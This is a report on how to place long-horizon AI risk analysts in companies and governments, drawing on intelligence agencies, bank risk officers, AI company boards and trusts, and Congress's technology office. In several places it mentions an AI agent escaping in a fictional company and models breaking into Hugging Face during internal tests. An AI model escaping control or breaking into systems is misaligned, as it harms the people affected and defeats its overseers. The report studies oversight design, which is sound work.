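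The Policy Planning Staff was the State Department's first office for long-range planning, according to *George Kennan Says Farewell to the Policy Planning Staff, 1950* (Langbart, 2019). Dean Acheson, a later secretary of state, explained that Marshall wanted the staff to look ahead, though "not into the distant future", and to see past the "smoke and crises" that occupied the operating officers (quoted in FPRI, 2016). *Planning for foreign policy* (Brady, 1977) describes how Kennan and five colleagues took an active part in shaping the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that helped rebuild Western Europe.

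Few long-range units have had a better start, but the staff is an odd example to cite in favor of long-range work. It made its name on an emergency assignment with a two-week deadline, from a secretary who had to act on the answer. Europe's collapse was urgent and also mattered for decades afterwards, so the staff did not have to choose between urgent and long-range work. An AI company may occasionally face such a problem. After an escape like the one in the fictional company, analysts may have the most influence if they take on the part of the crisis that will still matter in three years, such as the conditions under which agents may run at all.

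Kennan's planning staff also differed from a team embedded in an operating office. It worked for the secretary of state and helped make policy, which Kent would not have allowed his analysts to do. Davis points out that Kendall, who scorned Kennan's planners, wanted analysts to play much the same role.

The staff's later standing depended on more than where its offices were. World Politics Review's *Strategic Planning Gap in U.S. Foreign Policy* says the staff's influence and prestige have "plummeted" since the late 1940s. Drezner (2009) thinks later planners have suffered from comparison with an inflated memory of Kennan, and describes an inherent tension between planning and operational authority. A planning staff with no part in operations is easy to ignore, but taking on operational work or short-term writing for the secretary leaves it less time to plan.

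People who worked on the Policy Planning Staff judge it more favorably. Jon Finer, one of Kennan's successors, calls it a rare "oasis of strategic discourse" in a Wilson Center publication, although he also describes a tug-of-war between urgent and important tasks. Banks (2026), who spent three years on the staff, writes in *Avoid Trivia* that its way of working has varied since 1947 but that Marshall's advice remains central. Both have reason to be loyal, and even by their account the planners have to keep protecting their time from urgent tasks.

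Analysts and policymakers can be close without any formal arrangement. Davis mentions that for part of the 1950s the CIA's head of analysis and the director of the Policy Planning Staff, who had been at Harvard Law School together, drove to and from work together. They worked in separate offices but probably talked more than many colleagues on the same corridor.

### Analysts and operators in one centre

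The CIA ran a much larger experiment in 2015. Its analysts had long worked in a separate directorate from the operations officers who recruit and run agents, and for many years a turnstile and a checkpoint divided the two groups at headquarters. In March that year the director, John Brennan, announced "mission centers" that would combine analysts, operators and technical staff under one head. In *Unclassified Version of March 6, 2015 Message to the Workforce* (2015), he argued that the agency's greatest successes came from collaboration and that officials now faced more varied and more immediate problems. The CIA set up ten centres, six for regions and four for subjects such as counterterrorism.

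Amy Zegart, a Stanford scholar of intelligence, objected that this would spread a problem the CIA already had. In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *CIA officers and FBI agents, meet your new partner* (2015), she called the agency's counterterrorism analysts "too tactical" and said they focused on the next drone target. She asked who in the government would think about longer-term threats if the rest of the agency were organized the same way. Nakhleh, a former senior CIA officer, had the same fear. In *The CIA Reorganization and the Middle East*, he asked whether analysts would still be rewarded for reports on trends three to five years ahead.

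Brookings' *The CIA and the cult of reorganization* disagreed, arguing that there was no reason analysts could not do good long-range work inside a centre. It presented the gaps between centres as the bigger concern, because a new problem that fits none of them may go unnoticed. All three judgments were forecasts made in 2015, when the reform had barely begun.

Later assessments deal mostly with matters other than long-range research. The columnist David Ignatius interviewed several dozen CIA officers and veterans for *Keep the CIA on path to ‘modernization’* (The Day, January 2017). He reported that the reform had added layers of bureaucracy and that the agency had already made 14 "course corrections", but he thought the reform should continue. One senior operations officer told him that people now consulted each other instead of working in isolation. Steve Slick, director of the University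 of Texas's Intelligence Studies Project, warned against reversing the changes without a rigorous assessment of their effects. Ignatius didn't compare long-range research before and after the reform, so his column doesn't show whether Zegart was right.

Ignatius found that analysts did their daily work in the mission centres but still looked to the old analytic directorate for promotion. He treated this as a source of confusion, which it surely was for managers, but it also gave some protection to an analyst with an unwelcome conclusion, since the head of the centre did not control her career. The arrangement is a working example of close access combined with distant control over pay and promotion, although Brennan kept the directorates mainly to preserve professional skills.

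The FBI provides more direct evidence for Zegart's fear. In 2015, a commission that Congress had ordered to review the bureau's progress after the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that the work of analysts embedded in field squads favoured tactical and case support "at the expense of strategic analysis" (quoted in Cameron, *Analysis, and the question of trust*). Philip Mudd, who moved from CIA analysis to a senior FBI post, imagined how an agent would respond to a request for more analysis: "how many child molesters do you want me not to prosecute"? It is hard to defend forecasting against that argument. The FBI was an especially difficult place to embed analysts, because it is a police force that had long undervalued them, but an AI company during an outage or a break-in may reason in much the same way.

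A centre's head or a director can protect long-range work, but only if they want to. Intelligence Online's *À Langley, John Ratcliffe muscle les opérations au détriment de l'analyse* reported in November 2026 that the CIA's current director was strengthening operations at the expense of analysis, and that the analysts had noticed the shift.

### Does closeness slant the analysis?

After 1949, Kent grew more afraid that analysts would slant their work. He warned a colleague that analysts who "go downtown", to the policymakers' offices, would "begin to serve power rather than truth". But his lectures also describe errors that occurred without pressure from anyone.

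Kent called the problem "vested intellectual positions". When analysts first make a judgment, everyone knows that it's uncertain. If they call something probable, they may mean odds of three to one, which leaves a one-in-four chance that they are wrong. As months pass without new evidence, people forget that chance. Officials start to treat the judgment as a yes or no, and the analysts find it as hard to overturn as it was to write. Kent thought the worst case was a "Siamese twin", in which the analysts' estimate matches what the officials already believe, because then nobody looks for the flaw.

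He gave three examples, all about Soviet intentions. Analysts and officials both missed Moscow's move into Egypt in 1955, and both were slow to accept that the Soviet Union and China were splitting. The third example was Cuba, where Kent's own office judged in September 1962 that the Soviet Union was highly unlikely to put offensive missiles, partly because it had never stationed such weapons outside its borders. The CIA's director, John McCone, disagreed, but he was away and was relying mainly on intuition. After the missiles were found, Kent asked four of the president's leading experts on the Soviet Union, including Kennan, what they had believed beforehand. All four said they had agreed with the estimate.

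Brown draws the opposite lesson from Cuba. He argues that Kent's analysts failed to see how threatened the Soviet leader felt by American missiles in Turkey because they stood too far from American policy. That may be part of the explanation, but the four experts knew American policy well and made the same mistake. Kent's office had about as much formal independence as American analysts ever get. Neither closeness nor separation prevented the error, but someone assigned to build McCone's case from the available evidence might have. Davis suggests giving an analyst that job, and also studying what would follow if the unlikely event happened anyway.

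Analysts who work apart from decision makers can also develop their own bias. Schmitt cites Gates's account of a dispute in the early 1980s, when Secretary of State Alexander Haig asserted that the Soviet Union was behind international terrorism. According to Gates, CIA analysts set out to prove Haig wrong, and their early drafts left out extensive, well-documented indirect Soviet support for terrorist groups. Gates had a reason to tell this story, because he was campaigning to change the analysts' habits, but it fits a familiar pattern in which a unit that values its independence may come to enjoy contradicting the people it advises.

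Neither the WMD Commission nor the Senate Intelligence Committee blamed political pressure for the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, the case people usually raise against placing analysts close to decision makers. The commission concluded that the failure was "in large part the result of analytical shortcomings", as RAND quotes it, and said that analysts were too attached to their assumptions. The Senate committee's 2004 report examined complaints that officials had pressured analysts by asking the same questions repeatedly. No analyst whom the committee interviewed called the questions unreasonable, and some said that going back over the reporting had turned up information they had missed. The committee concluded that the probing had "actually improved" the CIA's work.

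These findings don't fully rule out closeness as a cause of slanted analysis. The Senate's remarks about repeated questioning, which Schmitt quotes, concern Iraq's supposed ties to terrorism, not the weapons estimate. They also rest on what analysts said about their own work, and Kent worried about slanting that an analyst may not notice in herself. Still, the record gives little support to his belief that closeness makes slanting incurable. It shows intelligent people sharing an assumption and failing to test it. In an AI company, where analysts and researchers often have the same training and read the same papers, that could happen wherever the analysts sit.

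Brown goes further and argues that officials mostly misuse intelligence after they have decided, by picking the pieces that support the decision. He suggests that analysts who take part earlier might reduce this misuse by helping officials reach a better decision. This is plausible, but he gives no case in which it worked.

The Brookings op-ed argued that sitting beside operators would threaten analysts' integrity only where covert action was involved, as some unfortunate experiences over Central America in the 1980s showed. In ordinary spying, analysts use what operators collect, but in covert action they may have to judge whether the operators' own programme is working. A risk analyst embedded in an AI research team nearly always has to judge her colleagues' work in this way, because the danger she studies comes from what they are building, so the reassuring parts of the intelligence record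 apply least to her.

Schmitt would counter slanted analysis by having analysts who work for different bosses assess the same question, then showing decision makers where the analysts disagree. A government could afford this, and perhaps a large AI company could too, but eight analysts could do it for only one or two questions a year.

Davis proposes a smaller change, which builds on the old practice of lending analysts to policy offices for a year or two. He would add tours of a week or even a day, in which an analyst brings her expertise to a decision and then returns to her own unit. His condition is that nobody should present her work on the tour as an intelligence assessment. In the fictional company, an analyst on such a tour could help write the restart rules on Thursday, and a colleague who had stayed in the unit would then judge whether they were good enough.

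## The case for reporting to a board or legislature

The colleague who stays outside the research team to judge the restart rules still works for the chief executive, who may want training to resume as much as the head of research does. The case for reporting to a board is that executives should not set an analyst's pay, choose her subjects or control who reads her work when she assesses their plans.

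Any one of these powers can spoil an assessment. An executive who sets the analyst's pay gives her a reason to soften her wording. If he chooses her subjects, he can have her study foreign hackers in a year when the company's own AI agents are the greater danger. And if he decides who reads the work, he can withhold even a blunt study of the right subject.

Within a company, usually only the board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. A minister has other superiors, but the legislature approves the ministry's budget and can make the minister answer for how it is spent. Directors and legislators may dislike bad news as much as executives do, but they have less to lose by admitting that the plan has a flaw because they did not write it.

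### The three lines model

Many companies organise their risk work on the Institute of Internal Auditors' "three lines" model. Operating teams take risks and have to manage them. Risk staff advise and challenge those teams, but usually answer to executives. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs and give the board "assurance", an independent opinion on whether the company's controls work.

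Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, applied the model to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). The operating teams at these companies build and release models, while the risk staff might test models for dangerous abilities or maintain the safety rules. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argued for internal auditors. His reasons were that dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go undetected, that models can spread rapidly, and that developers did not seem to follow best practice in governing risk.

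A long-horizon analyst fits most naturally among the risk staff, whose reporting line normally ends with an executive. If her forecasts are slanted or her team is absorbed into incident work, there will be some trace of it in drafts and timesheets. A company could therefore have its auditors check for both problems every year without moving any analysts. The auditors can't tell whether her forecast for 2030 is right, but they can compare her first draft with the version that reached the directors and ask who made the changes, or count the weeks her team spent on incidents instead of its agreed studies.

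Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it helps only if the auditors can recognise bad practices. Capture is the most serious of these problems for a team meant to be independent. Executives can capture auditors without changing the reporting line, for example by offering the best of them good jobs in the business.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses practical choices such as how much technical information auditors should see, how often they should audit, and whether they should be employees or outsiders. Outsiders are more independent, but each one who sees an unreleased model adds a security risk. A board that wants its own long-horizon analysts faces the same tradeoff.

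The paper adds that internal audit could help companies meet their duties under the EU's Code of Practice, which divides risk work much as the three lines model does. The code requires adequate resources for risk oversight as well as daily risk management, so a board committee with no staff to do its reading would fit that requirement poorly. The code also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including giving the staff who assess risks the incentives and enough independence to reach unbiased conclusions, which is similar to the argument about pay. But the code lets companies decide how to do this, and it does not require long-horizon analysts to report to the board.

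### Risk officers in the banking crisis

The best data on reporting lines come from banks, where a chief risk officer typically leads the risk staff. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied up to 372 American banks in the crisis of 2007–08. They compared banks by whether a chief risk officer was among the top executives, and whether that officer reported to the chief executive or directly to the board. They measured performance by return on equity and by buy-and-hold returns, meaning the gain or loss of an investor who bought the shares at the start of the period and kept them.

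Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did better in those years, often by losing less. The usual measures of good governance, such as the independence of the directors, mostly did not predict better results. The contrast suggests that independent directors were not much use by themselves and may have needed someone to bring them bad news.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, collected data by hand on how the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) organised their risk staff. They used the data to build an index of how strong and independent those staff were, based on factors such as the risk officer's rank, the officer's pay relative to the chief executive's, and how active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored high in 2006, before the crisis, had less exposure to large losses in 2007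 and 2008.

The later version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, published in *The Journal of Finance* in 2013, reports that the high scorers also had fewer bad loans and better operating and share performance in the crisis years. It extends the comparison to 1995–2010 and finds that banks with a higher score had lower "tail risk", the danger of rare but very large losses, and a higher return on assets afterwards. The longer period makes the result more convincing, because 2007–08 was a single event that hit every bank at once, and a bank could have come through it well by luck.

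It is hard to tell whether the reporting line itself protected the banks. A cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and refuse to buy bad mortgages, in which case the board's caution saved the bank and the reporting line was only a sign of it. In the 2010 version of their paper, Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for size, profitability and the chief executive's pay, among other things, and compared each bank with itself at other times between 2000 and 2008. They also tried to account for the possibility that a bank's earlier risks had shaped its later controls.

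This accounts for lasting differences in banks' attitudes to risk, but it can't fully account for changes in those attitudes. If the directors of one bank became alarmed in 2004, they might have strengthened the risk office and cut the riskiest lending in the same year. The statistics would then tend to make the risk office look responsible for the reduction in risk.

The index also combines several things, so a bank could score well because it paid its risk officer handsomely, whoever that officer reported to. Only the study by Aebi and colleagues therefore bears directly on the choice between a board and a chief executive, and it covers one crisis in one country. It measures the benefit in share prices and profits, and we could not use even a precise estimate of that benefit to work out how many dangers an AI company would notice or miss.

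American law later required certain large banks to have a board risk committee and a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and that committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* points out that banks might comply while treating the requirement as "nothing more than a nuisance". An AI company that adopts board reporting because a regulator requires it may likewise benefit less than a bank that adopted it voluntarily.

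*Risk governance*, another study of American bank holding companies, examines "risk appetite" practices, in which directors decide how much risk the bank will accept. After regulators intervened, banks that adopted these practices at board level significantly improved their headline performance. This is also an association, and banks that were already recovering may have found the practices easier to adopt. But it suggests that an AI company's directors, and not only its executives, should agree with the analysts in advance on which warning signs would justify a delay.

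### Can an AI company copy a bank?

Much of a bank's risk work is short-term and measurable. A trading desk can estimate what it might lose over the next day and check the estimate a day later, and lenders have decades of defaults to study. Directors who hear from a chief risk officer every quarter soon learn whether her warnings are reliable, but a long-horizon analyst may retire before anyone can check her most important forecast. She would be wise to give the board some forecasts for next year as well, even if she cares more about the longer-term ones, so that directors can judge her record.

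A chief risk officer also often has authority over limits and can refuse a position that is too large, while the analysts considered here only write and advise. If the banks with board-reporting risk officers did better because those officers could block trades, then an AI company that copies the reporting line without the authority will not get the same benefit.

The directors of an AI company also have different interests from those of a bank. A bank's losses fall partly on its shareholders, so the directors they elect have a financial reason to listen to the risk officer. But much of the harm from an AI system that escapes control would fall on people who own no shares in the company. A board that looks only at profit could therefore rationally carry on even after reading an excellent forecast of that harm.

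Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. That gives directors a reason to act on a long-horizon risk forecast but doesn't require them to. The political scientist Sarah Kreps said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Experts in the same article thought Anthropic's arrangements gave it wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

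Like risk officers at banks, long-horizon risk analysts at AI companies have an incentive to please whoever controls their pay, since that incentive has little to do with how far ahead they look. But an AI company's directors don't get the feedback that helps a bank's directors tell a good risk officer from a bad one.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, leads the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian news article drawing on TechCrunch, that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. This is more power than most boards have, because the committee can stop a product without first dismissing anyone.

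However, a veto over release does not apply to tests inside the company, and the models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during such tests. The veto also does not cover most long-horizon questions. For example, a company can let AI systems do most of its research by 2029 through many small decisions, so nobody submits the overall decision for approval.

Paul Christiano, who could probably do a long-horizon analyst's job himself, joined the committee in September 2026. He helped develop the method of training models on human feedback while at OpenAI, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He called the committee's job of overseeing risk management "important and challenging",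 and asked the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Given these public statements, he is unlikely to need an analyst to tell him that the danger exists.

He will still need somebody to gather the facts. Public accounts of the committee mostly cover its powers and members, and it is much less clear whether any analysts work for it rather than for management. OpenAI has said that it briefed the committee regularly after the July break-in, but managers choose what to include in a briefing. If the committee relies on the company's own risk teams, executives can also change what information it gets by reorganising those teams. Constantin describes a dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded one such team, its preparedness team.

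### Anthropic's trust and its board

Anthropic has an extra body above its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created it because the law on public benefit corporations allows directors to balance public and private interests but doesn't make them directly accountable to the public. The trust holds a special class of shares for this purpose, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

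The trust's main power is over who sits on the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust's shares carry no right to profits and no vote on most other matters. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on those matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic (2026) priced its share offering on 18 November and expected to complete the sale two days later, so this structure should now be in force.

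The trustees have the kind of financial independence that matters most, because they hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) stated when the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined them in July. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the others as of October: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a security think tank; and Stubbs. One of the five places was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his judgment as a trustee. But trustees are more convincing as supervisors of executives if they don't go on to join them, and requiring them to wait a year or two before taking a job at the company would be only a small burden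 on it.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can also block important company decisions, under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. From a close reading of the filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its membership partly supports his view, although one member is an economist who managed a financial crisis and so probably has experience with ignored warnings.

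The trust's directors did not always have a majority in practice, either. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) counted seven board seats in early October, before the share sale. Four were for the trust to fill, but one of those was vacant. The trust's choices therefore held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break a tie.

For an analyst, the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board probably matters more than the trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, names the committee's two members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, though Narasimhan has plenty of experience with products that can kill people if they are tested badly.

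It would also be better to send an unwelcome report to the committee than to the full board, because the full board includes the two people who run the company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is a director, and Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs the board. KSL adds that Anthropic used an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei on the nominations and governance committee, which would otherwise have to be independent of management. An analyst who reports to a board should find out which directors will read her work.

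The trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks, according to Kahn. It is less clear whether they hear from analysts directly. *The Filing*, a blog post on DEV Community, says that the trust receives regular safety briefings and can ask for outside reviews of the company's risk reports. This account is unofficial, but if it is accurate, the trustees can get a second opinion on what the company tells them. The trust's only certain remedy is to replace directors, which takes far too long to affect a decision due within days. It might have more effect on long-horizon work, because a director who ignored three years of forecasts could lose the seat.

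### Congress and the Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was the best-known attempt to place long-range technical analysts under a legislature. Congress created it in 1972 and first funded it in 1974. Its job was to give members and committees objective analysis of complicated scientific and technical subjects, from acid rain and climate change to health care and lie detectors.

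The office's founders took care to guard against slanted analysis. A board of twelve members of Congress, six from each party and six from each chamber, governed the office, so neither party could direct it alone. Congress funded it, assigned its work and received the results, and no president or department head had a role. This was about as pure a case of reporting to a board as there has been in government.

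The office was large, productive and long-lived compared with most long-range units. It produced about 750 studies in a little over two decades. By the end, it had an annual budget of $21.9 million and a legal limit of 143 full-time staff, and it used contractors for particular projects. Several European parliaments set up similar offices.

Congress still stopped funding the office at the end of 1995. A 1980 book by the journalist Donald Lambro had called the office unnecessary and accused it of duplicating work done elsewhere in government, and the Reagan administration liked the book. When Republicans won both houses in the 1994 elections, some of them regarded the office as wasteful and biased against their party. Amo Houghton, a Republican representative, protested that Congress was "cutting off one of the most important arms" it had. Congress did not repeal the law that set up the office,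 so the office still existed in law.

People still disagree about whether the office was biased. Its board was balanced between the parties, but any study of a disputed technology is likely to disappoint someone, and the disappointed members belonged to the body that funded the office. An analyst inside a ministry can sometimes turn to another minister or the legislature for protection. The office served only Congress, so it had no other source of support when the majority there changed its mind.

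Congress later rebuilt some of the capacity it had lost, this time inside a larger agency. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, started a small technology assessment programme in 2002 and turned it into a full team in January 2019. The team began with 49 staff and has since grown to more than 100. A team inside a large audit agency that Congress needs for other reasons is harder to close than an office that only does long-range studies. However, the team's head answers to agency leaders who have their own priorities.

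A legislature that wants long-horizon analysts for AI could copy this, or fund them for several years at a time so that one election can't end their work. Multi-year funding would not have won over critics of the Office of Technology Assessment, but they would have had to sustain their opposition for longer to close it.

### What directors don't see

The main objection to having analysts report to a company's board is that boards meet only a few times a year, their members have other jobs, and most of what they know about the company comes from its managers. In the fictional company, the risk committee met five days after the decision to restart training. Analysts who report to that committee would have an independent reader, but the committee may be poorly informed and may read their work too late.

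Analysts can partly correct this by giving directors information that managers did not select, but the directors have to understand it. In *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, Hau and Thum (2024) return to their earlier study of German banks, which found that banks with more competent supervisory boards had smaller losses in the financial crisis. They argue that when a board can't supervise managers properly, the managers are free to pursue strategies with high risk and poor returns. Weak boards and weak banks may share some other cause. Still, directors probably gain little from a memo they can't follow, whether it is about mortgage securities or how AI agents behave in tests.

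The usual reply is dual reporting, in which the analysts' head answers to both the board and the chief executive. Large American banks must have their risk officers report this way, and heads of internal audit commonly report similarly. The chief executive is present every day, and the board can protect the analysts from the chief executive if necessary.

In 1946, a State Department research staff that reported to two superiors spent much of its time on disputes over authority. Dual reporting is likely to fail in the same way if both the board and the chief executive can assign work. It has a better chance if each controls different aspects of the team's placement. The board's committee could approve the annual plan of studies, the budget and the head's pay, and only the committee could dismiss the head. The chief executive would provide offices, computing power and access to meetings and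 records, and could request extra work up to an agreed share of the team's time. Both would receive the same version of each study on the same day.

The rule on dismissal is the easiest to write. Under *Circular 2017/1* from FINMA, Switzerland's financial regulator, a bank's governing body appoints and removes the chief risk officer and the head of internal audit. An AI company could adopt that wording almost unchanged.

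Under this arrangement, the head of the fictional company's team would have been in Thursday's meeting because she reported directly to the chief executive. If the others had overruled her, she could have called the chair of the risk committee that evening, and the chair could have convened the members on Friday instead of waiting for Tuesday. She would rarely do this, because if she called the board every time she lost an argument, the others would start meeting without her, and her contract could not prevent that.

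Dual reporting therefore still depends on the chief executive's goodwill for information, and the bank studies don't show how much this dependence weakens it. Aebi and colleagues compared risk officers who reported directly to the board with those who reported to the chief executive or elsewhere, which provides little evidence about officers who report to both. Directors can at least check for withheld information by seeing the analysts without executives in the room at each meeting, as audit committees already do with auditors, and asking what requests went unmet.

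A government AI office could have a similar arrangement. Its head would work for a minister from day to day but send an annual long-range assessment to the legislature and the minister at the same time. The minister would then have good reason to read it before legislators asked about it.

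## Whether urgent work displaces long-range work

A law can require the head of an AI office to send legislators a long-range assessment every year, but analysts still need some months free of urgent work to write it. In the fictional company, one AI agent's escape stopped or threatened the 2029 study within a week under two of the three placements. How much long-range work a team loses over a year depends mainly on how often crises occur and how many analysts each one occupies. Analysts can also lose their long-range work in a year without a crisis.

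### Why the nearer task wins

James March and Herbert Simon wrote in their 1958 book *Organizations* that "daily routine drives out planning." They expected someone with both well-defined and open-ended tasks to do the well-defined ones first, even when there was no great hurry. People are drawn to tasks with clear goals and explicit deadlines, and a long study has neither for most of its duration. An analyst who gets four requests for comments on a Monday morning will probably answer them before returning to a study due in the autumn, and that may take until Wednesday.

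Managers soon break a crisis into tasks as well defined as routine work, such as reading forty transcripts by noon or drafting the report to the EU by Friday.

Rewards for measurable work can further displace long-range work. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) models an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Suppose an analyst divides her week between short incident reports, which her manager can count, and a long study, whose quality nobody can judge for years. She likes the job enough to work a full week for her salary, and an hour of either task tires her equally. If the manager then pays a bonus for each report, she gains by moving hours from the study to the reports until she spends none on the study. In the model, this happens however small the bonus is.

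In the model, the manager may do best to pay no bonus, even for easily measured work. On a flat salary, the analyst has no financial reason to prefer either task, so she can divide her week as the manager asks. Real analysts often care about their subject and would give up less of the long-range study than in the model. But a promotion system that counts short reports has much the same effect as a bonus.

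Holmström and Milgrom also advised employers to put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, so that each job could have its own rewards. This advice supports having a separate unit, whether or not Kent was right to fear slanted analysis.

Over several years, urgent work can also create more urgent work. Repenning (2001), in *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development*, modelled a manufacturer that launches one product a year and takes two years to develop each. In the first year, engineers do early work such as finding out what customers need, and in the second they design and test the product. They always have two products in development, and when time is short they give priority to the one nearer its launch. One project manager said that "the only thing they shoot you for is missing product launch".

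Skipping the early work does no visible harm until the following year, when the share of design tasks that go wrong is

p + q × (1 − f)

Here f is the share of the early work that engineers completed the year before, p is the error rate when they complete all of it, and q is the extra error rate when they do none. Engineers must redo the faulty tasks, and some of the repairs also go wrong, so 100 design tasks take 100 ÷ (1 − error rate) attempts. That is 125 attempts at an error rate of 20% and 200 at 50%. The extra attempts use up the time for early work on the next product, which will then have even more errors.

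In Repenning's example, a company that completes 60% of its early work one year completes about 70% the next year and almost 95% the year after. A company that completes 40% completes only about 25% the next year and eventually none. A single bad year can move a healthy company from the first path to the second. The simulated company recovered from one year with 20% too much work, but it never recovered from one with 25% too much, even though its workload returned to normal.

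The spiral doesn't start if a company has enough people to cope even after skipping all its early work, or if the early work takes more time than it saves. Otherwise, the busier the staff normally are, the smaller the shock needed to start it. Managers are slow to learn this because moving engineers to a troubled product helps that product within weeks, while the damage appears a year or more later. They may then blame the skipped early work on undisciplined engineers.

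The model applies to risk analysts only if their long-range work prevents later crises. Repenning could cite several studies showing that early design work has later benefits. Comparable evidence for AI risk analysis is hard to find, and some of the crises that take analysts away from that work, such as an outage or a lawsuit, would happen whatever the analysts had written.

### What the eight analysts lose

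A team can lose most of its long-range work without any spiral. Suppose each crisis takes all eight of the fictional company's analysts for three weeks, and they need another week to recover and return to their study. Six crises a year then take 24 weeks and leave 54% of the year for long-range work. Twelve crises take 48 weeks and leave four weeks, or 8%. If the company may take only two of the eight analysts for each crisis, twelve crises leave 77% of the team's time for long-range work.

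| Crises a year | Time left if all eight go | Time left if only two go | Chance of six weeks without a new crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54% | 88% | 50% |
| 12 | 8% | 77% | 25% |

The last column assumes that crises begin at random, at a steady average rate. With n crises a year, the chance that none begins in the next six weeks is then e^(−6n/52), or about 50% at six a year and 25% at twelve. This chance is the same however long the team has already gone without a crisis.

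These gaps matter because some work has to be done without interruption. Suppose one part of the 2029 study takes six uninterrupted weeks, and the team must restart it after each crisis. Even if a second crisis during the four weeks lost to the first adds no further delay, the team will need about 13 weeks on average to finish that part at six crises a year, and about 25 weeks at twelve.

The 77% is an average across eight people. If the same two analysts always go, the other six lose no time, but those two effectively become incident responders. If the company picks two analysts at random each time, each analyst loses an average of about 12 weeks a year and has about a 71% chance of going six weeks without a call.

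Limiting how many analysts can be pulled into urgent work leaves crisis teams with less help, which companies may forget when they announce a limit. Eight people provide 24 person-weeks of help over three weeks, while two provide six. Over twelve crises, the shortfall is 216 person-weeks, or about four people's work for a year. A company that promises to take only two analysts per crisis should hire about four more responders, or it will probably break the promise in the first bad month.

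All these calculations treat the number of crises as fixed. Suppose instead that the company would have twelve crises a year if nobody did long-range work, and that a full year of long-range work by all eight analysts would prevent six crises the next year. If everyone goes to every crisis, the team settles at spending about 14% of its time on long-range work, with about 11 crises a year. With a limit of two, it settles at about 87%, with about seven crises a year. The figure of six is invented, and the true number may well be close to zero. But a team can have good reason to set a limit even if its work prevents far too few crises to cause a spiral like Repenning's. In this simple version, a full year's work would have to prevent more than thirteen crises to cause such a spiral.

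### The Counterterrorist Center before 11 September

The CIA's Counterterrorist Center is probably the best-documented case of urgent work displacing long-range analysis. The agency created it in the 1980s, after a task force under Vice President George Bush called for one place to bring together all intelligence on international terrorism. The Center formally reported to the CIA director but, according to the 9/11 Commission staff study *The Performance of the Intelligence Community*, was "effectively embedded" in the directorate that ran the agency's spies and covert action.

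The Center's priority was tactical analysis, which looks at a particular person or group to help officers plan an operation. Strategic analysis looks for patterns and gaps over a longer period, and the Center's overstretched analysts could rarely do it. The Center also had trouble recruiting, because talented analysts preferred to stay in the CIA's analytic directorate.

In 1996 and 1997, American intelligence agencies received new information that Osama bin Ladin headed his own terrorist organisation and chose its targets, rather than merely financing other people's attacks. The agencies were slow to put this together. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of its final report, describes a six-page national estimate from 1997 that mentioned bin Ladin in three sentences and did not mention al-Qaeda. The agencies completed no further national estimates on terrorism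 before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

By 1998, one analyst at the Center had written a long, comprehensive paper on the whole organisation. Her supervisor thought it unpublishable, divided the subject into four papers and gave them to four other analysts. Two of the papers took more than two years to appear, and the other two were still unfinished at the time of the September 11 attacks. The 9/11 Commission's staff blamed a shortage of analysts and the pressure of daily reporting. The supervisor may have been right about the draft, but dividing the subject left no single person responsible for describing the whole organisation.

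George Tenet, the CIA's director, recognised the lack of strategic analysis in late 2000 and appointed a senior manager to deal with it. The manager briefed him in March 2001, and in July the Center set up a strategic assessments branch, whose new chief started work on 10 September, the day before the attacks. People inside regarded permission to add about ten analysts as a major bureaucratic victory, but the Center struggled to find them.

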